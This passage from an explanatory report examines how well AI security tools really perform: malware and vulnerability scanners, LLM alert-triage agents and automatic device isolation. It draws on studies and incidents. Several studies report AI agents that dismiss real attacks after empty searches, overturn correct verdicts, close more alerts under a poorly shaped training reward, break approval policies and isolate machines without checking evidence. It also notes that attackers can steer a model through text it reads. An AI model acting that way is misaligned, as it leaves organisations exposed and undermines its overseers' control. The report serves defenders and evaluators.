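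Survey questions also use the same words for very different situations. "Acting on its own" might mean closing a duplicate alert or disconnecting a payment server, and respondents who imagine the server will express less trust than they show in their daily work with minor alerts. The university's analysts willingly filed the assistant's evidence but rejected about a third of its verdicts. A single question about whether they trusted AI would not have captured that difference.

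People can also express more trust than they act on. *AI Security and Trust* describes a survey of 450 security leaders by Torq, which sells AI for SOCs. Depending on the task, 91% to 97% were confident that AI could do the work, but only 37% used it for triage. The most common complaint about AI in triage (34%) was that it needed too much human review, and 40% said missed threats reduced their trust. Leaders can believe that AI is capable of triage in general and still doubt a particular product, or find that checking its work takes as long as doing the job themselves.

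People may also misjudge how much they rely on a tool. In the experiment with drone alerts, participants' trust ratings did not show which interface was riskier. An analyst who says in a survey that they check everything may be describing what they intend to do, or what they did when the tool was new.

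## Tests of automated scanning: how stable the results are

Surveys and field studies show how teams use their tools, but not how often the tools are right. Scanning is easier to test than most security work, because researchers can repeatedly run a scanner on files or code for which they already know the correct result.

Tests of automated scanning can measure three properties. A scanner is repeatable if it gives the same result every time it scans the same file or code. It is correct if its results match the facts. It is stable under change if it stays correct when the software it scans or attackers' methods change. Repeatability is the easiest to check because testers don't need to know the right answer, while stability is the hardest because they can't know what will change next.

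### Scanning files for malware

A malware scanner examines a file, ideally before it runs. Older scanners look for sequences of bytes from known malicious files. Machine-learning scanners give the file a score between 0 and 1, based on its raw bytes or on structural features such as the header that tells the computer how to load it. If the score is above a threshold, the product blocks the file or sends it for further checks, often in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the file can run without doing harm.

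As with alerts, false positives are discovered sooner than misses, because the sandbox clears the file or an employee complains that a program won't start. Missed malware may stay hidden until another scanner flags it or investigators trace an attack back to it.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026), Canale tested malware detection models on 184,103 Windows programs, some harmless and some malicious. One model, MalConv, is a neural network that reads raw bytes. When the harmless programs came from familiar build tools, the software that turns code into runnable programs, MalConv found 99.92% of the malware while wrongly flagging one harmless file in 1,000. With its threshold at 0.5, it sent only 0.09% of harmless files to the sandbox.

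Canale then left one family of build tools out of the training data and tested MalConv on harmless programs made with those tools. MalConv sent 29.9% of these programs to the sandbox, which amounts to 2,990 false alarms per 10,000 harmless programs instead of nine.

Raising the threshold would not have helped, because MalConv scored 18% of the unfamiliar harmless files above 0.999. A threshold high enough to flag no more than 1% of them would have caught no malware. This failure is easy to miss in the AUC, a common summary measure that gives the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. MalConv's AUC still looked good after falling from 0.999993 to 0.958.

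Canale's explanation is that MalConv had learned to recognise build tools more than malware. A later version that reads whole files did no better, so the problem wasn't that MalConv had read too little of each file. The original test was also easier than it looked, since just counting how often each byte value occurs in a file gave an AUC of 0.990 on familiar tools.

A company could therefore see almost no false alarms for a year, then find that the scanner flags nearly a third of the programs from a new supplier. The year's results would have given no sign of this. The earlier calculations about clean records assumed that future cases resemble past ones, but the new supplier's programs differ from those scanned before.

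LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and used structural features, held up better. On the unfamiliar build tools its AUC was 0.9996, and it still found 99.2% of the malware. But structural features can also make a model unreliable. Nearly all the malware for Apple computers in Canale's data came in a format that runs on more than one type of processor. A model that read only file headers had an AUC of 0.999, but this fell to 0.54, close to chance, when the malware stopped using that format. In practice, that failure would probably lead to missed malware rather than many false alarms.

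An ordinary office is unlikely to see MalConv's exact failure. The tools that Canale left out were Microsoft's own, used for PowerShell and much other common software, and any commercial scanner will have trained on plenty of that software. Failure is more likely with programs that a company writes itself or builds with an unusual compiler. The experiment shows how a scanner with a good record can start to fail, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to customers.

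Slower changes also erode accuracy. Canale trained LightGBM on three months of files and tested it on the next eleven. Its AUC never fell below 0.9986, but a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Malware from families the model had never seen grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total, and the model caught 70% to 96% of it, compared with 97% to 99% for familiar families. Canale recommends watching the alert rate instead of the AUC. This would reveal the extra false alarms, but not the missed malware from new families. Monthly retraining kept detection at 95% or better.

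Attackers can also change their files deliberately. Adding random or harmless padding got at most 1% of malicious files past MalConv. Padding calculated with full knowledge of the model got 2.6% past with one kilobyte and 16.8% with ten.

### Scanning code and systems for vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, such as a missing password check. Scanners look for vulnerabilities in two different ways.

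A system scanner lists the software installed on a company's machines and compares the versions with a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The comparison is essentially a lookup, so its results are highly repeatable, but it can find only published flaws.

A code scanner reads a program's source code to find flaws that nobody has reported. Traditional scanners follow fixed rules, such as checking whether text typed by a user can reach a database command unchecked. AI scanners use a language model to read the code and suggest possible flaws, and some then test these suggestions by trying to trigger the flaws. Both kinds produce a list of findings, each with a location, a type of flaw and usually a severity. AI scanners often add a demonstration of the flaw and a proposed fix.

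Developers discover false positives by investigating the findings, which can take hours. They learn of a missed flaw only when another scanner, a researcher or an attacker finds it.

### How many reports hold up

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and publishes running totals. Anthropic (2026) reports that the models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities by 2 November 2026, and that outside security firms had judged 6,009 of the 6,376 they reviewed (94.2%) to be valid. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports a share of 90.8% in May, when the firms had checked 1,900 candidates from one model, Claude Mythos Preview.

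The 94.2% figure covers only the candidates that the firms reviewed, a sixth of the total. Anthropic prioritises the more severe candidates, so the rate among the other 31,590 may be higher or lower. The figure also counts real bugs that had already been reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although a slow one. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to them. Anthropic lowered its totals in November because some earlier reports were duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

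Maintainers may confirm far fewer vulnerabilities than a scan reports. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs in billions of phones, cars and servers. In May 2026, somebody with access to Mythos scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the project a report listing five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that curl's security team spent several hours on the five and agreed with one. Another was an ordinary bug, and three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already described.

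In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Curl team's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

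The scanner had found a real defect in 41 of the 45 reports (91%), which is close to Anthropic's 94.2%. Only five of the defects (11% of the reports) were vulnerabilities by the curl team's standards. The 11% figure is more useful to a team deciding what to fix first, but it may be unusually low because curl had just raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities and is among the most thoroughly examined programs in the world. In September, an Anthropic researcher had also used the scanner to find a high-severity flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

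Better reports have not reduced the maintainers' work. Stenberg writes that invented vulnerabilities have practically disappeared since spring 2026. But in May, Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024. A detailed, plausible report also takes longer to dismiss than nonsense. The maintainers were so overloaded that they accepted no vulnerability reports in July.

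### Flaws the scanners missed

A scanner whose findings are all genuine can still miss many flaws. *Revelio* (2026) presents an AI scanner for memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. On the CyberGym benchmark, the scanner produced no false positives but found only 69% of the known vulnerabilities.

Revelio found 175 vulnerabilities, while two other AI tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, found 55 and 39. Revelio's total included 122 that Claude Code, Codex and a third tool all missed. Revelio's developers ran the comparison, so they had an interest in the result, but the gap is large.

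The Mythos scan of curl gives a rare chance to check a negative result. The report stated "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found" and listed what the scan had covered, including all versions of HTTP (the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages) and "ftp full depth" (FTP is an older protocol for transferring files). It added that the result was consistent with curl's history of heavy testing.

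Two weeks after the curl team received the report, a researcher at the security company Aisle reported a memory-safety flaw in curl's HTTP/2 code. According to curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026), the flaw was present in several years of releases, up to the one current in May. In October, curl (2026) published an older flaw in the FTP code, reported by the same researcher. A third flaw, in code for live web connections, is credited to Anthropic and a researcher working with Claude, so the laboratory behind the first scan later found a flaw that scan had missed.

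The curl team rated all three flaws low severity, and the first affects only programs that use an extremely rare option. Still, the May report was wrong about the category in which it had found nothing. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the code since 2001 (SecurityWeek, *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, 2026). The October release fixed another 22 (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026).

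### Agreement between repeated runs

If a scanner gives different answers about the same code, some of them must be wrong or incomplete. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) checks for this problem in a scanner that searches for code resembling flaws developers have already fixed, then has an AI agent judge each match. The researchers ran it ten times on one version of Pillow, an image-handling library. The search produced the same matches every time, but the agent's judgements varied.

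The ten runs reported similar numbers of findings, between 125 and 147 each, but the findings themselves varied. Of the 243 different findings across all ten runs, only 56 appeared in every run and 55 appeared in just one. That is an average of five or six unique findings per run, and an eleventh run would probably have added about five new ones. A manager who saw only the totals would have missed this variation and thought the scanner fairly steady.

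Agreement on the findings, the part that developers read, was only 23%. Across all 8,115 matches it judged, the agent gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 93.1%. The second figure makes the agent look much more consistent because most matches were harmless, and the agent usually gave the same verdict on those. Overall accuracy is misleading in the same way when real attacks are rare.

Running the scanner more times produces more findings, up to a point. Three runs recovered 75.8% of the 243 findings on average, and five recovered 85.7%. Some of the extra findings may not have been real flaws.

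Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small web applications. They work for Snyk, which sells a rule-based scanner, and they used that scanner's findings as the reference. Of Claude's 158 findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not match, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

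Consistent findings may be more likely to be true, but Tal and colleagues found clear exceptions. One application contained code that looked open to SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a database query. Claude reported the flaw in all 25 runs, but the function only printed the query and never contacted a database. In another application, Claude reported SQL injection in all 25 runs and was probably right. Snyk's scanner, which is built to give the same results every time, missed that flaw in every run.

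One Claude configuration produced identical results on the largest application in all five runs, missing the same group of file-access flaws each time. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Google's Gemini was by far the most consistent model over three runs, but Claude detected more. AI that judges security alerts can also repeat its errors. When Canale ran a model twice on the same 169 alerts, the model gave identical verdicts, including the ones that dismissed real attacks.

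Repeating a scan helps only if the scanner missed the flaw by chance. If each run has an independent chance *q* of finding the flaw, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 50%, five runs all miss it only about 3% of the time. If the model can't detect that type of flaw, *q* is zero and more runs won't help. A team then needs a different kind of scanner, which is why Tal and colleagues recommend using AI and rule-based tools together. Snyk has a commercial interest in that advice, but in the benchmark each type of tool did find flaws that the other missed.

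Results may also fail to carry over to different software. The configuration that gave the same results on every run of the largest application had an F1 score of 75% against Snyk's reference over the whole benchmark, but only 40% on that application. This is a single example, and all the applications were small. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that language models do best on software like their training data, such as popular open-source projects, and less well on factory control systems or the software inside medical devices. If so, a hospital can't learn much from a scanner's results on curl about how well it would check infusion pumps. MalConv had a similar problem with unfamiliar build tools, but nobody seems to have measured the problem as carefully for vulnerability scanners.

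### What "no findings" means

A clean scan makes a flaw less likely, by an amount that depends on the scanner's recall and on how likely the flaw was beforehand. Let *p* be the probability that the code contains a certain type of flaw and *r* the scanner's chance of finding it. If the scanner raises no false alarms, the probability that the flaw is there despite a clean scan is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*)

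If *p* is 50% and Revelio's recall is 69%, a clean scan lowers the probability to 24%. If *p* is 90%, which may be realistic for a large old program, a clean scan lowers it only to 74%.

A second clean scan would reduce the 24% probability to about 9% if the scanner's misses were random. If the scanner misses the same flaws every time, more clean scans leave the probability at 24%.

A clean result from a malware scan is more likely to be correct because most files are harmless. If 1% of incoming files are malicious and the scanner catches 99% of them, about one in 10,000 of the files it passes is malicious. If the malicious files are new and the scanner catches only 70% of them, the worst monthly figure in Canale's test, that rises to about 30 in 10,000.

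A clean result also applies only to what the scanner examined. Curl's developers make about ten changes a day, so a month after a scan the code has changed about 300 times. A system scanner's result depends on its catalogue too. Before June 2026, no catalogue could have listed the curl flaw from 2001, so for 25 years system scanners would have passed software that contained it. Scanners can easily identify curl when it is a separate file, but it is built into the code of many programs, where scanners may miss it.

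There is little direct evidence of how teams come to treat a clean scan as clearance, and no published study seems to have measured how often it happens. Stenberg offers secondhand accounts of the pressure to get a clean scan: some companies have contracts that require them to deal with scanner alerts within a set number of working days, and some users have deleted parts of their operating system to silence the alerts. Deleting a component stops the alert, whether or not the flaw posed any danger on that machine, and may break other software. Deadlines can also lead to rushed patches, which cause outages.

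In another case, a large American power company's scanner flagged a copy of curl on a Windows machine, and the company asked the curl project to update it. Stenberg explains that the project could not do so safely, because another application had installed that copy and only that application's maker knew how it had been built. The company needed to find out which application used the file and whether the flaws mattered there, which it could not learn from the alert or by making the alert disappear.

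The caveats on a clean result probably also get lost as it passes through an organisation. The engineer who ran the scan knows which code it covered and which types of flaw it looked for. Many software teams release new versions automatically if the scanner reports nothing serious, so the release system records only a pass. A manager or customer who later sees that pass may reasonably conclude that somebody has established the software is safe.

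Stenberg still expected more bugs to be found after the Mythos report. He wrote in the same post that these were "absolutely not the last bugs to find", and more reports arrived while he was drafting it. But he has worked on curl for almost thirty years, and a customer who read "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found" would have had much less reason to doubt that result.

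## Tests of AI that closes alerts and isolates devices by itself

A scanner lists findings for someone to act on, while other tools close alerts or isolate devices without waiting for a person to decide. Researchers measure how often these tools are wrong by simulating a company or replaying recorded attacks, so that they know the right answer for every alert.

### A cleaner queue with fewer attacks in it

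Canale, who tested the malware scanners, also simulated a company of 200 people and 343 devices, modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. Detection software that used no language model combined weak signals about each person, device or service into alerts. The scored part of a two-day run included 73 attacks. The software raised 114 alerts, which covered 39 of the attacks and included about 33 false alarms a day.

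A language model then triaged every alert. It received up to 25 of the events behind each alert, plus background such as the person's job, their usual hours and whether they were on call. If it answered "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed the alert. Canale tried Google's Gemini 4 and a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| | No model | Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
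| False alarms a day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Attacks with at least one open alert (of 73) | 39 | 22 | 27 |
| Share of open alerts that concerned attacks | 57% | 88% | 88% |

Both models closed about 90% of the false alarms. Flash-Lite also closed every alert about 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44%), and Gemini 4 did the same for 12 (31%).

The last row of the table shows how a team could come to trust this arrangement. Analysts would find that nearly nine in ten alerts concerned attacks, but they would see no sign of the attacks that had disappeared.

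Both models missed attacks because they classified real events as harmless, and neither ever cited an event it had not received. Letting the models search for more evidence helped somewhat. Flash-Lite went from keeping 30% of the 73 attacks to keeping 47%, but its false alarms rose to 18.7 a day. Gemini 4 improved only from 37% to 41%, with 9.3 false alarms a day.

### Empty searches and second thoughts

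Searching for evidence can mislead an agent. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity that included one multi-stage attack. They gave an AI agent 1,247 alerts from those days, one at a time. The attack had caused 225 of them, and harmless activity had caused the other 1,022. For each alert, the agent searched the logs, then dismissed the alert or escalated it to an analyst.

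The researchers tried five common ways of organising the agent's work, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The simplest allowed up to three searches and one answer. Others allowed more searches, took a majority vote of three investigations, or had the model review its own answer. The simplest method did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst dismissed 70.2% and processed more than six times as much text as the simplest.

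Agents often treated an empty search as a sign of safety. One method let the agent run up to five searches, choosing each based on the results of the previous one. The agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned any records, but 30.3% when at least one did. This difference may be partly because attacks that leave few records are harder to recognise. But a search can also come back empty because the agent looked at the wrong machine or the wrong hour.

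Across the five methods, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of these (18%) were attack alerts. Attack alerts also made up 18% of the whole set, so the lack of records was practically no evidence that an alert was harmless. Dismissing such alerts still looks sensible in daily use, because more than four in five of those dismissals were correct.

In four of the five methods, agents had found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody checks a dismissal afterwards.

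Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse. In one method, the model changed 95 verdicts on review, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The model made most of the first method's changes without new evidence, so it was mainly reinterpreting what it had already read.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, a system that splits the work between several agents. One gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. Another challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third decides the case or asks for more evidence. AIDA dismisses an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing the alert.

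AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and wrongly escalated 12 harmless ones. It escalated 23 of the 26 attack alerts that all five earlier methods had missed. Analysts received 18.4% of the alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% under the other methods. AIDA ran an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, and it cost about 11 cents an alert.

The debate between agents probably explains little of the fall in missed attacks. The deciding agent overturned 31 verdicts, all correctly, but in every case the first agent had wanted to escalate a harmless alert, so the debate reduced false alarms. In a smaller test, the first agent working alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. The fall in missed attacks more likely came from the first agent's instructions, which tell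 it to treat an empty search result as inconclusive.

The test may also have been easier than it looks, because two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules, without investigating any of them, would have worked slightly better than AIDA. The developers had refined AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario, which may have given it an advantage. AIDA caught only one of the five attack alerts that did not come from website scans. However, in a second scenario with a wider range of attacks, AIDA, with its instructions unchanged, caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms.

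With the same procedure, five openly available models caught between 9% and 100% of the attack alerts, and the largest caught 61%. Replacing the model in a product update could therefore make the product much better or much worse.

### Limiting in advance what the model may close

Even a careful agent will dismiss some attacks, so a team may want to limit which alerts it can close. Canale tested such a policy in a second version of the simulated system. Rare, severe signals, such as a program reading stored passwords, went straight to analysts. So did any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more from the detection software. The model could close the remaining alerts only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9.

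Canale also improved the detection software to follow the links between people, devices and services, so evidence about a laptop also raised its owner's risk score. Over three simulated two-day periods, the software found 127 of 209 attacks. Analysts would see 102 of the 127 whatever the model did, but whether they saw the other 25 depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 dismissed none of those 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

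No losses in 25 cases is a short record, compatible with a true loss rate as high as 11% by the calculation used earlier for isolations. Canale then ran three more periods, in which Gemini 4 erased four of the 23 attacks that depended on it.

Canale's summary also gives the policy too much credit. When Canale replayed the first three periods and let Gemini 4 close any alert, only four of the 127 attacks had all their alerts closed. Most of the improvement over the earlier test came from the linked evidence, which usually gave each attack several alerts. Under the policy, Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that contained signs of an attack, but another alert about the same attack always stayed open.

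A policy like this matters more when the model is poor. Canale tried a small model that an organisation could run on its own machines. The model erased 15 attacks under the policy and would have erased about 22 without it. Even a model that closed everything the policy allowed could have erased only 25 of the 127 attacks.

The policy's confidence requirement had no effect on the small model. All the model's training examples stated a confidence of 0.9, so it gave that figure with every answer and always met the requirement. A limit on which alerts the model may close is safer than one that depends on its stated confidence. Attackers can also influence the model's verdicts through text they control that it reads, which is another reason to set the limit outside the model.

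Training can push a model towards closing alerts as well. Canale trained the small model further with a reward of +1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, +0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst and 0 for sending a false alarm. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* on average, and sending it to an analyst earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore pays whenever

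1 − 2*p* > 0.5*p*, or *p* < 0.4

In the earlier example, where reading an alert cost $20 and a missed attack cost $50,000, closing an alert made sense only when *p*, the probability that it was an attack, was below 0.04%. After training with this reward, the model closed 57% to 86% of alerts from types of attack it had not been trained on, up from 36% before. The reward is a plausible cause of the increase, but Canale could not confirm it. Making the penalty for closing an attack alert five times larger helped in one run but not in another.

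The system's largest weakness was in its detection software, so limits on the model could not help. Canale had tuned the detection rules, including exceptions that suppress common false alarms, on 16 types of attack. The system found 88% of attacks of those types but only 17% (14 of 81) of attacks of ten other types. The software never raised an alert about the other 67, so the model had no chance to assess them. A team that tests its automation only on familiar attacks would not discover this weakness.

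How a team imposes a limit matters too. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested how two language models planned responses to 200 real incidents from a financial company's SOC. A policy required approval before anyone isolated or restored a machine. With the policy in their instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke it much more often and GPT-5.2 slightly less often. A simple program that checked the plans against fixed rules removed all 466 unapproved actions. The plans were proposals for an analyst to review, so the 466 probably include some isolations the analyst would have approved.

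Strict limits can also stop a useful response. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) restricted defence agents to actions listed in advance and rejected any report in the wrong format. The agents contained a simulated attack in 13 of 18 trials by blocking network connections. In one trial the agent chose to do nothing, and in the other four the software rejected the agent's report, which avoided any risk of disconnecting the wrong machine but didn't stop the attacker.

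### Isolating devices without approval

Canale fed a model's verdicts on the 73 attacks in the first test into another simulation to see what harm automatic response would do. In one arrangement, an analyst reviewed every alert. In the other, the system immediately isolated the device after a "malicious" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed the alert after a "benign" verdict, and left the rest to analysts.

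| | Analyst reviews every alert | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Analyst reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions a day | none | 16 |
| Automatic actions against harmless activity | none | 2 a day |

The two medians cover different sets of attacks, so comparing them makes automation look better than it was. Analysts contained half of their 32 attacks, or 16, within 28.7 minutes, which is close to CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes. The automatic system contained only 17 attacks in total, so it stopped at most one more than the analysts in that time, and possibly fewer. Its advantage was probably in the first ten minutes, which matter most against the quickest attackers.

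Canale gave the analysts a realistic delay but does not mention giving them an error rate. If they missed about a fifth of the attacks, as analysts working without AI did in Microsoft's phishing trial, they would still contain about 25 attacks.

The system probably missed most of the lost attacks by closing their alerts. Of 76 alerts a day, it acted on about 16 and passed six to analysts, so it closed about 54. A team could keep the automatic isolations and have analysts read the other 60 alerts. The system would then no longer miss attacks by wrongly judging alerts benign, but analysts would save only about a fifth of their reviews. Canale did not test this combination, but it fits the earlier calculation that closing an alert unread requires far more certainty than isolating a laptop.

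One automatic action in eight was taken against harmless activity, for instance by isolating an engineer who was dealing with an incident. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced this to about one in eleven, still far from the 99% precision Microsoft sets for automatic isolation. The proportion would be much higher in most real companies, because they face far fewer attacks than the simulated one, which had about 49 a day. If attacks were 100 times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the system would still take two wrongful actions a day but only one correct action a week.

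Models that choose their own actions can be even less restrained. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four leading models of the time on 40 simulated incidents each. In each, an attacker progressed from a phishing email towards stealing data, while the model could search logs, isolate machines, block web domains and reset accounts. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often disrupted something harmless as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at least one wrong containment action in 45% of incidents, and GPT-5.2 in 82.5%.

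Claude looks more careful partly because it took no containment action in 15 of its 40 incidents. Each of the four models took at least one wrong action in between 70% and 83% of the incidents in which it did act. Each also took at least 45% of its containment actions before checking trustworthy evidence about the machine, domain or account concerned. Every incident contained a real attack, so the test doesn't show how often these models would disconnect someone when there is no attack.

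### Why the published figures differ

Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), who work for Amazon Web Services, report a much more favourable result for the company's own agent in *SIR-Bench*. They took 129 patterns from records of real incidents, varied them with a language model's help, and acted them out in test cloud accounts to create 794 cases. The agent identified 97.1% of the 475 attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the 319 false alarms. They compare this with experienced analysts, who typically find 85% to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. However, the analysts' figures come from ordinary SOC work, not from the same cases.

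| Test | Share of cases that were attacks | Attacks missed | Harmless cases escalated or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canale, first test, two models | 57% | 31–44% | 8–10% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, five common methods | 18% | 40–70% | up to 7% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA | 18% | 3% | 1% |
| Begimher and colleagues | 60% | 3% | 27% |

These tests count misses differently. Tsegai and colleagues count each dismissed attack alert as a miss, although all 225 attack alerts came from one campaign. The best of the five common methods escalated 134 of them, and an analyst who followed up a few might well have found the intruder. Canale counts an attack as missed only if the model closes every alert about it. Under Canale's policy, Gemini 4 closed 109 of the 395 alerts it received that contained signs of an attack. Counting each closed alert as a miss gives a miss rate of 28%, but Canale's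 rate is zero because the model left at least one alert open for every attack.

The table also leaves out attacks that never caused an alert. In the three periods in which Gemini 4 erased nothing, Canale's detection software missed 82 of the 209 attacks, so the company would have known about only 61% of them even with a perfect triage agent.

How useful these results would be in practice depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are attacks. When the Amazon agent reports an attack in its own test, it is right about 84% of the time. If only 1% of cases were attacks and error rates stayed the same, it would be right about once in 28 reports, and AIDA would be right about 45% of the time. At the 0.01% base rate measured in one large SOC, AIDA would be right about once in 120 reports.

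The logs an agent can read also limit what it can conclude. The Amazon agent worked from records of actions taken in a cloud account, which do not show what programs do inside a machine. It correctly dismissed 82.7% of false alarms about cloud settings but only 47.8% of those about malicious files. Canale's simulated company, by contrast, logged every part of its systems. Canale also ran the detection software on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which contained 169 cases of staged attacks. When allowed up to 100 false alarms a day, the software produced only one correct alert, which covered 19 of the cases.

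The Amazon agent often reached the right verdict without finding out much about the attack. Engineers had listed what a good investigation should discover beyond the alert, such as which data the intruder opened. The paper gives the agent's overall score on these findings as 41.9%, but that is also its score in the best of four categories. The others range from 18.0% to 35.7%, and weighting all four by their number of attacks gives about 34%. The category results for false alarms also imply that the agent dismissed about 69% of them, rather than the reported 73.4%. After an incomplete investigation, a team might isolate the machine named in the alert but miss another that the attacker had reached.

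### Testing alongside commercial security software

A company that buys a defence agent will usually run it beside software that already acts on its own. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, tested this arrangement with Microsoft Defender on a network of eight machines. Their agents chose which of Defender's protective rules to switch on, and did not isolate devices or close alerts. An automated attack tool sold by Horizon3.ai, where Prinos and Brush work, then tried to break in 20 times over nine days.

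Defender's own automatic containment accounted for nearly all of the 4,758 recorded blocks. Rules chosen by the agents accounted for 51, or about 1%, so a tester who looked only at the total would have greatly overestimated how much the agents blocked.

Defender's behaviour also changed during the test. Two attacks on the same network with the same settings led to 111 recorded containment events on 18 May 2026 and 991 on 20 May. Alerts left over from earlier attacks had raised Defender's risk ratings for the machines, which may explain part of the increase. In later attacks, Defender contained essentially one user account, so a single decision could lead to hundreds of blocks. Still, measuring Defender on 18 May would have given a customer a poor idea of what it would do two days later.

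Containment sometimes carried over from one test to the next. In early trials, Defender isolated machines and restricted accounts, and the next few attacks achieved almost nothing. A careless tester could have credited the agent with this. Prinos and Brush began clearing old alerts and releasing isolated devices between tests, but they had to release restricted accounts by hand because Defender couldn't do it automatically.

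Defender's logs could not show how well some rules worked. For one group of rules, Defender logs each process at most once an hour. A rule against stealing passwords from memory logged 55 events while the attack tool made 370 attempts, and most of the 55 came from ordinary Windows processes. The rule may have missed the attempts or stopped some without logging them. Prinos and Brush recommend checking a product's logs against the attacker's record of what worked, which a security team can do only if it stages the attack itself.

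## Incidents in which reliance on automated security failed

Wrong verdicts, which tests like Canale's measure, caused few of the publicly known failures. In five of the seven cases below, the software's verdict was apparently right or no verdict was involved, so better precision and recall would not have prevented those failures.

| Kind of failure | Case | Did an automated check give a wrong answer? |
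|---|---|---|
| Analysts misread a correct action | Microsoft Defender, spring 2025 | No |
| An attacker provokes containment | Laboratory network, 2026 | No |
| Past success replaces a check | CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | Yes, it approved a faulty file |
| The team loses its console | Microsoft Defender, December 2025 | No verdict involved |
| Scanners find flaws faster than staff can safely repair them | US banks and the NSA, November 2026 | Apparently not |
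| People dismiss correct alerts | 3CX, March 2023 | No |
| A faulty rule flags harmless software everywhere | Microsoft Defender, November 2025 | Yes |

### A correct action that looked like an attack

In spring 2025, somebody at an unnamed organisation typed their login details into a phishing site. Microsoft's Defender software, which the organisation relied on to handle such incidents, successfully detected this and within minutes disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several managed devices.

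But the analysts didn't know that Defender had imposed the restrictions. They saw them across the network and concluded that an attacker was moving between machines, or had already compromised much of the organisation. They escalated the incident as an emergency and involved the security leadership before further investigation traced the restrictions to Defender. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper published by the SANS Institute, treats the incident as an example of automation whose effects staff cannot easily interpret. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) recounts the details.

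This mistake is easy to make because failed logins on many machines can be caused by an attacker who has taken over many accounts or by software containing an attacker who has taken over one account.

According to Microsoft, Defender's console puts a tag and a yellow banner on any incident where the software has intervened, and a diagram shows which accounts it has disabled. If a company copies its incidents into another system, the only label Microsoft describes is "(attack disruption)" at the end of the title. An analyst who works mainly from that system, or from calls to the help desk, could easily miss it. CSO Online does not report where these analysts were looking, how long the emergency lasted, who lifted the restrictions, or whether anyone disconnected healthy systems to stop an attack that was already over.

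This incident would count as a success in a measure of precision, because the verdict was right. But it took senior staff away from other work. Teams could learn to check whether Defender was responsible before they raise an alarm, but that habit is also risky. Attackers lock people out of their accounts too, and a team that has been embarrassed once might assume Defender caused the next lockout.

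### Containment that an attacker provokes

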